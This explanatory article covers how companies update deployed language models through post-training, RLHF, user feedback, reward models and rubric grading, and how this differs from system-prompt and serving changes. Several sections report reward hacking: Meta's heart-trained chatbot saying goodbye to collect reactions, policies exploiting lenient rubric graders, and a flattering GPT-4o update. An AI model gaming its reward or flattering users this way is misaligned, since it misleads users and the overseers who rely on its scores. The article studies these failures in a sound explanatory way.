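# How deployed language models are updated through continuing training and feedback

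## What changes when a deployed model is updated

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next piece is and picks one. Companies such as OpenAI (which runs ChatGPT), Anthropic (which runs Claude) and Cursor (which makes a code editor and a model for it called Composer) sell access to these models and keep changing them after release. Some changes come from further training on people's ratings, behaviour and complaints, while others involve no training. Users cannot easily tell which kind of change was made because they see only that the answers are different.

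### Weights, base models and post-training

A model calculates its output using *weights*, numbers that training adjusts. For example, a model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" because training moved its weights to values that produce this result. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Companies keep old checkpoints, which makes a *rollback* to an earlier version possible. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it and returned to the earlier one because its monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

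Training starts with a very large body of text, which the model learns to predict. This stage produces a *base model*, which makes a poor assistant. The *RLHF Book*, an online textbook on training with human feedback, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave the right name and then ran on into the governor of Florida, some calendar entries and a note about plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, replied with two sentences giving the name and the dates of the two terms. Both models had the fact, and the difference between their responses comes from *post-training*, which covers all the training after the base model.

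Post-training relies mainly on two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example responses. For example, a person writes a good short story about a bear at the beach, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text when asked for such a story. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses to a prompt instead of imitating examples. Each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, or any one component of it, is called a *reward signal*. For a programming task, it might be the share of automated tests that the code passes, and for a chat, it might draw on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

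In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. *On-policy data* are responses that the policy itself produced. If Monday's checkpoint writes some code and the company trains that same checkpoint on the user's reaction, the data are on-policy. If the company keeps the reaction for a month and uses it to train a later checkpoint, the data are not on-policy, and the training corrects behaviour that the later checkpoint may no longer show.

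### Where the recipe came from

OpenAI combined these methods in InstructGPT, a set of models based on GPT-3, and others copied its approach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts which response people would prefer. Third, the researchers used the reward model's score as the reward for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

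The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$. Training fits these numbers so that differences between them predict people's choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have even odds. A lead of one point means that the reward model expects people to choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. In the third step the policy does not simply chase this score. It maximises, on average,

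$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from the first step and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was after the first step costs about $2.3\beta$. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and the penalty discourages the policy from drifting to strange responses that happen to score well.

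The results supported post-training. Contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion weights, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full-sized GPT-3. These preferences came from one group of judges and one set of customers' prompts, though contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

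### The loop

InstructGPT was developed through a small feedback loop. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction, so contractors wrote the first prompts. The researchers trained early models on these prompts and put those models on a public test page. The prompts that customers typed there became most of the data for the later models. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that the second and third steps of the method can repeat indefinitely. New comparisons of the current best policy's responses are used to train a new reward model, which is then used to train a new policy.

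A deployed model is generally updated in a cycle of six steps. A company serves a version of the model to users, records what they ask and how they react, and turns the records into training examples or scores. It then trains a candidate on them, tests the candidate, and releases it if the results are good enough. The cycle repeats with records from the new version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Cursor's cycle in almost exactly this order, with billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) going into each round.

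A new version of a deployed model is sometimes the previous version with extra training, but both versions may instead be trained separately from the same earlier model. In Cursor's live loop, the new checkpoint comes from adjusting the weights of the current one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a different process for updating GPT-4o, which was the default model in ChatGPT for about a year. OpenAI takes a base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses, then runs reinforcement learning with many reward signals. Staff often test small adjustments to this process separately and then combine them in one candidate. Cursor's larger releases also go back to a shared starting point. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

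Updates to deployed models have become much more frequent. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the machine-learning newsletter Interconnects described automatic updating from user feedback as just getting started. Its article *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* cited only one chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3, and left open whether its updates had been switched on. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year without changing the name. In August 2024, VentureBeat reported, users learned of a new GPT-4o about a week after they had begun using it. OpenAI conceded in its release notes that it could not say exactly how the new responses differed, only that users tended to prefer them.

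Named releases continued and also became more frequent. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and in between it updated GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming them. Cursor is an extreme case, releasing a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours.

### Four changes that look alike

A response depends on more than the weights. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $s$ for the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message), $m$ for any stored memory about the user, $x$ for the conversation so far and $c$ for the settings under which the company runs the model. A response $y$ is then a random draw:

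$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, m, x;\ c)$$

A company can change $\theta$, $s$, $m$ or $c$, and a user who types the same $x$ before and after may notice any of these changes. Only training that produces a new $\theta$ is post-training.

New weights can change anything about a model, including what it knows. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in January 2025, it moved the end of the training data from November 2023 to June 2024. Rewording the model's instructions could not have added those seven months of general knowledge.

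A system prompt is text, so a company can write a new one in an afternoon. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt. Such changes can also lower a model's performance. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found that the line lowered scores on one of them by 3%. It removed the line four days after release and described the episode in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

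The same post gives an example of a serving setting. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company chooses how much they write by default. On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. A third fault, a bug, affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. From then on, it deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so Claude went on working with less and less record of why it had made its previous choices. People described the result as forgetfulness, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) makes explicit that the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

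Serving settings can also change by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking for people on its two quicker options, and unintentionally shortened it for 25 days for people who had chosen "Extended". In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

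Stored memory differs from the other three in that it affects one user at a time. ChatGPT has kept notes about users since April 2024, and a year later it began to draw on their past chats more widely. The mechanism is plain: OpenAI explains that relevant information from earlier conversations may go into new ones, much as a user's own custom instructions do. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that consists of ordinary files, plus an automatic instruction telling the model to look at them first. So two people can put the same question to the same checkpoint and get different answers, and neither has a personally trained model. (Teaching a model *when* to save a memory is another matter. That can be post-training.)

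### Hard cases

Product names are a bad guide to whether a model's weights have changed. In March 2025, developers who requested "chatgpt-4o-latest" from OpenAI began to receive a new version without changing their code. The weights had changed under the same name, so by the definition above this was an update through post-training. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro as a separate product that thinks for longer, but stated that it uses the same underlying model as o3, so the new name marked a difference in how the company ran the model. Often, public information is not enough to tell whether the weights changed. For example, in a note on GPT-5.3 Instant from March 16, 2026, OpenAI promised fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which either new weights or a new prompt could achieve.

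Users can get different weights either because post-training has created a new checkpoint or because a change in deployment has switched them to another existing one. When a company restores an old checkpoint, for example, users get different weights without any new training. The same happens when software routes a conversation to another model, as ChatGPT did in 2025 with conversations that showed signs of acute distress.

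A company can also train a small add-on set of weights, usually called an adapter, for a single customer. In the common low-rank design, the original table of weights $W$ stays frozen and the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter changes the model only for that customer, and the change counts as post-training because training produced numbers that help determine the output. An adapter can serve the same purpose as a long memory file, but a customer can read a memory file and delete a sentence, which nobody can do with $B$ and $A$. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but they don't specify whether these would use adapters or full sets of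 weights.

The last case is a prompt edit that reverses a trained habit. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter its users. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, then began rolling back the update the next day. Willison (2025) published the old and new prompts side by side. OpenAI had originally instructed the model to try to match the user's "vibe", and now instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the problem and that the new wording was a stopgap until the earlier model was back.

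The distinction is easier to see with a later habit, which OpenAI addressed without a rollback. During training, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures, and GPT-5.5 developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction against this to Codex, its coding tool. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who prefer the original behaviour. Adding the instruction changed the model's behaviour but not its weights, so it was not post-training, and the underlying habit will last as long as the checkpoint does.

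When a company trains on its models' own output, anything that shaped that output, including a system prompt, can still affect the next version's weights. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the system prompt for a "Nerdy" personality. Yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it, and OpenAI later found many responses mentioning these creatures among the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

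## What counts as feedback, and what each kind measures

Training requires a judgment of each response, and companies get these judgments from six main sources. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short program that sorts invoices by date. The company can pay a contractor to compare two versions of the program, or it can run the program against tests. It can have another model grade the program, and this grade is called *AI feedback*. It can also record whether the user presses thumbs-up, copies the code, or complains in the next message ("it puts March before February"). These last three are *user signals*, actions that developers treat as judgments of the response.

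| Source | What it observes | What developers take it to show | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | Which response a paid judge picks | Which response is better | Days to months later | Judges apply the instructions they get, and often lack the user's context |
| Explicit ratings | A thumb, heart or star | The user was satisfied | Within minutes, if at all | Few people rate, and many reward tone |
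| Implicit behaviour | Copying, editing, leaving, coming back | The response was useful | Seconds to weeks later | People leave when they succeed and when they give up |
| Written corrections | The user's next message | What was wrong | With the next message | The message may express a new or purely personal wish |
| Automatic checks | Whether the output passes a test | The task is done | Within seconds or minutes | A test covers only what its author thought of |
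| AI feedback | A model's choice or score | What a careful person would decide | Within seconds | Graders have consistent errors that training can exploit |

All six are stand-ins for the quality of a response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a grader model's score as a sum, which describes human ratings equally well:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

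Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $B$ is bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Noise, such as a slip of the thumb, raises scores about as often as it lowers them, so it averages out over many ratings, but bias does not. If users consistently overrate cheerful responses, another million ratings will only measure that bias more precisely, and reinforcement learning will make the model more cheerful.

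### Paid judgments

Contractors' rankings, which InstructGPT relied on, depend heavily on the developer's instructions. Anthropic once asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses. A refusal is always harmless, so their choices favoured evasive replies, and the resulting assistant often replied "I can't answer that". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) told a new set of judges that when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. The measured gap in harmlessness between Anthropic's safety-trained assistant and one trained only to be helpful became much smaller. The researchers attributed this mainly to the instruction, though they had also changed their supplier of workers.

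Contractors also judge conversations in which they have no stake. Airbnb tried to fix this by collecting judgments from its customer-support staff while they worked. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which a model offers two replies to a customer's message. The staff member picks the better one, records whether they will use it and why, marks which retrieved help documents were relevant, and adds any the model missed. Forty staff did this for more than 5,000 cases.

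Reviewers then checked these judgments against what staff had sent to customers. Agreement on document relevance was 0.92, compared with 0.44 under the old process, in which annotators worked from logs. Agreement on preferences was 0.83, up from 0.64. Updating the model took weeks instead of three months. The gains in quality were smaller. Helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713, but training on the old kind of annotation had already raised it to 0.691.

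The Airbnb pilot also distinguished the responses staff preferred from the ones they used. Training on clear preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred responses that staff had also used gave a helpfulness of 0.718 and a citation accuracy of 0.137. Presumably staff check a reply's sources more carefully when they have to send it to a customer. Timing affected only judgments about missing documents, which staff identified more reliably during a conversation (76.5% agreement) than after it (63.9%).

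### Ratings: Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a response to leave a "love" reaction (a heart), and they do so on about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses hearts rather than thumbs because hearts were most strongly associated with new users still being active in the second week. Thumbs-up was also associated with staying, and thumbs-down with leaving. These associations don't prove that better responses kept people around, since people who already like a product probably leave more hearts.

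The team trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million responses to estimate the chance that a user would give a response a heart. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, although usually the user just hadn't bothered to react. Responses with hearts made up 10% of the examples, about a hundred times their natural share, so P[Love] scores are more reliable for ranking responses than as literal probabilities. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on 10,000 fixed prompts strongly predicted the change in hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95.

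Meta then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used separate reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
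|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is small in absolute terms, about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. For the lighter weighting, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

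Much of what went wrong happened because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to get one, and training on P[Love] made the model say goodbye more often, whether or not the chat was over. The most heavily weighted version answered a user's gibberish with one goodbye after another. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

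Both love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became bubblier. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and a lower safety score in both love-trained versions.

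### Behaviour, and results that users cannot see

Behaviour covers far more people than ratings do, because everyone either continues a conversation or stops, but it is harder to connect to a particular response. Whether someone returns next week depends on their work, their friends and rival products as well as what the model wrote. Han and colleagues therefore warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts.

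Users' reactions also cannot contain information that the users lack. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion weights) that did tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one set of tasks, users could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the task was done. The judge, a separate model, read the users' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which users had thanked the assistant.

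In Kongsilp's shopping tasks, by contrast, the users knew what they had received. Models in those tasks ended up worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81 over 97 runs). The customers were simulated, so 80% is not an estimate for real support desks. But the same problem can arise whenever a customer is polite and can't see the result, and both conditions are common at real support desks.

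### Corrections in users' own words

Users can explain what was wrong in a written follow-up, but not with a heart reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such follow-ups in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of user messages as further attempts at the same request that included feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, the share with feedback was 83%, because people still talking by then are mostly trying to get something fixed.

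The researchers, most of them at Meta, call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, which has two versions. In *User-Guided Rewrites*, a model revises its poor response using the user's follow-up. For example, if the user wrote "Could you provide more details?", the revision adds details. The revision and the original then form a pair of preferred and rejected responses. *User-Based Rewards* needs no follow-up. A model summarises the user's past conversations into a "persona", such as someone who likes statistics and short answers. The model being trained writes 64 responses to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst form the pair.

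Both versions train on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without running reinforcement learning against a reward model. For a persona $p$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it increases

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

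where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The value goes up as the policy makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to where each started.

The results below are for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. UserEval is the share of its responses that o3, an OpenAI model, chose over ChatGPT's original responses when asked to judge as the user would. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a general test of instruction-following, corrected for response length.

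| Training | UserEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Fresh rewrites, ignoring follow-ups | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-Guided Rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-Based Rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting alone. Information about users added less: on UserEval, follow-ups added 5.7 points and personas added 3.4, and on AlpacaEval each added less than one point. Ten people preferred the trained models' responses to the untrained model's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they did not compare them with responses from models trained without user information. In a separate test, simulated users pointed out mistaken steps in maths solutions without correcting them, and training on rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

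Two details of the method weaken the link to real feedback. First, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team kept the users' messages but regenerated the assistant's responses with Llama, so users' complaints were paired with responses they hadn't seen. Second, the corrections needed heavy filtering, which the team did with reward models, so the selection of human corrections depended on AI feedback. Without filtering, User-Guided Rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the user evaluation instead of 23.4.

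### Is natural feedback too noisy?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) argues that user feedback is often an unreliable guide to improving a model's responses. The study used chats from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. Praise was a doubtful guide, partly because some users had praised a model for complying with a harmful request. The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. For responses that had drawn complaints, they had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the complaint. On the LMSYS data, a reward model chose the complaint-informed response only 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it was not.

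Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion weights on 20,000 replacements of each kind. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered scores in all four. In the worst case, Mistral-7B trained on WildChat data scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess at unstated wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely.

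Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges instead. They planted errors in good responses, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model tried to repair each response once with a user-style correction and once without, and a judge shown the planted error checked the results. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of errors without the correction and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. Telling the model only that something was wrong also helped.

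A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared repairs made with and without user feedback, without being told what the error was. For Gemini 3 Flash's repairs, it chose the version made without feedback more often (38% to 27%, with the rest ties). Don-Yehiya and colleagues then kept only the cases where the repair made with feedback fixed the error and the other did not. The judge still picked the fixed response only 54.6% of the time. It was more accurate on Qwen3-8B's repairs, at 80.9%, probably because those errors were easy for it to spot. A judge is least reliable on errors that a similar model could not find unaided, and those are the errors where a user's correction is most useful.

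Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that correcting a model's response helps the model repair that response, but they did not train any models. Their evidence from real conversations is also weaker than their evidence from planted errors. In the real conversations, fix rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen, but a response counted as fixed if it addressed the complaint, whether or not the complaint was right. When people checked a sample of those verdicts, the agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

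Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new questions, which is closer to what a company needs to know. Biased judges may well explain their head-to-head comparisons, but are a less convincing explanation for the training results, because the same GPT-4 judge, with the same instructions, mostly favoured models trained with feedback on MT-Bench and rejected them on WildBench. A judge that fails only on hard questions could produce some of that pattern, but seems unlikely to explain all of a 20-point gap.

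Later training experiments favour a middle position. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each token in a response before and after the model sees the user's next message $o$:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. Given the objection, the extra words are less likely, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training discourages them. If the next message is unrelated, $A_i$ stays near zero and training changes little, which limits the damage.

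Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen for containing feedback raised its IFEval score from 83.9% to 85.0% and improved its results on the other benchmarks. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, so its scores don't depend on a potentially biased judge. Training on randomly chosen conversations still raised the IFEval score to 84.5%, but lowered the score on hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. *WildReward* (2026) found that reward models trained on feedback from real conversations matched or beat conventional ones, including some many times larger. Natural feedback is therefore usable, but on current evidence the gains from training on it are modest and depend on selecting the right conversations.

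### Automatic checks and AI feedback

When a task has a checkable result, software can do the checking, so nobody has to decide whom to believe. A compiler accepts or rejects a program, and a maths answer can be compared with the known one. Reinforcement learning has improved models most on such tasks, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. But a check catches only the errors it tests for. If the tests for the invoice program contain no invoices from different years, a program that ignores the year will pass.

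Developers increasingly use AI feedback for advice, explanation and tone, where no such check exists. The developer writes a description of a good response. A grader model uses this description to evaluate one response or compare two, and the result becomes the score for reinforcement learning.

In *Constitutional AI*, the written description was a "constitution" of 16 short principles about harm. The method had two stages:

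1. A helpful but unguarded assistant answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. It then criticised its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, up to four times. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewrites.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A grader model saw both with one principle, such as a request to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it gave the two options became the label. About 183,000 of these labels, together with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model for reinforcement learning.

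People therefore still judged helpfulness, and AI feedback replaced them only for harm. Bai and colleagues had first tested models as judges on 221 pairs of responses covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the models picked the better response well over 90% of the time. Crowdworkers later found the assistant trained with this feedback less harmful than earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But with too much training, it became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

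Anthropic still works this way, but its constitution for Claude has changed from a list of standalone principles to a document, published in January 2026, that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. The company expects reasons to carry over better to new situations, though it keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions. The announcement gives no figures on how often Claude's rankings match people's.

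### Rubrics and the errors of graders

A *rubric* is a checklist for one prompt, whereas a constitution applies to every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls rubric-based training a standard method for tasks without checkable answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grader marks each criterion as true or false of the response. The reward is the total weight of the good things done and the bad things avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria, with every weight treated as positive.

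Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: advises emergency care (5), asks about allergies (2) and recommends an unsafe dose (−3). A response that advises emergency care but doesn't ask about allergies earns 5 points, plus 3 for not recommending an unsafe dose, so it scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. The policy generates several responses to the question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In *Autorubric* (2026), grading cost about $12 for a run of 50 training steps.

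Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, measured how accurate graders are. Their reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Compared with human graders in medicine and science, the panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal importance to criteria that were met and criteria that were not. That is about as well as human graders agree with one another. Against the panel's majority vote, cheaper graders varied widely:

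| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

All three graders wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly withheld it, and the policy learned to exploit this bias during training. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, all three panel models rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, or crediting a claim that the response had only implied.

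Graders also have biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* lists preferences for long answers, flattery and responses that include praise of their own quality. Having a model write the rubric too can introduce further errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor responses that earn full marks under model-written rubrics.

A better grader does not make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal, which persisted when the answers were shortened by 42% and when the judge came from another model family. The judges without a rubric are also models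 and may miss real corrections, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge did, so their preference does not prove that the original was better.

*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple remedy, which is to remove a random selection of criteria from the reward at every training step so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best when a stronger judge graded responses to unfamiliar questions. This makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot penalise faults the rubric omits.

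## Building each new version in stages

Companies usually turn feedback into a new version in stages. They sample conversations, collect preferences, train a reward model, fine-tune on the best responses, and finally train the model on comparisons between better and worse responses. Rerunning these stages can change a model a great deal even when the base model stays the same. The *RLHF Book* gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers updated the post-training.

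*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually full account of such a process in a live product. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by the following March, 19 to 41 days apart. Meta started training each version from Llama 3.1, a general model with 70 billion weights, rather than from the previous version's weights, so one version influenced the next mainly through the conversations it produced.

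### From conversations to comparisons

The product generates millions of conversations, far more than people can judge, so Meta cuts them down in three steps. It first removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks. It then uses a small model to find prompts with nearly the same meaning and drops most of the duplicates. Finally, it adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the sample consists of opening turns, because first impressions matter. It also limits each character to 3% of the sample, because a few popular characters could otherwise shape how all the others talk.

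Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two responses. Some work from logged conversations, while others chat with the character themselves and judge every turn. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses. In separate sessions, they mildly provoke the character to see whether it stays in character. Meta discards pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, since a reward model could otherwise learn to score responses by those features.

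People often disagree about which response is more engaging. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs, then trained reward models on their judgments. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. When the test used one annotator's label per pair, accuracy stayed at 59.0%, so a team relying on that test would have concluded that training had not helped. Noisy labels were less of a problem in training, since a reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair reached 71.0% on the unanimous pairs.

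### The reward model and its loss

Reward models for comparisons usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength $p$, and the chance that response 1 beats response 2 is $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. If $p = e^{r}$, this chance becomes $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, the formula behind InstructGPT's reward model. Training then lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted people's choices. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ it is

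$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

| Lead of the preferred response | Predicted chance that people prefer it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training focuses on the pairs the model ranks wrongly, because the pressure to widen the preferred response's lead equals one minus the model's predicted chance that this response is preferred. The pressure is 0.73 for a pair ranked wrongly by one point and 0.27 for a pair ranked correctly by one point.

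The basic loss treats slight and strong preferences alike. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert explains that Meta changed this for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the preferred response's lead before calculating the loss. The margin depended on how much better annotators had rated that response. With a margin of 1, a one-point lead gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

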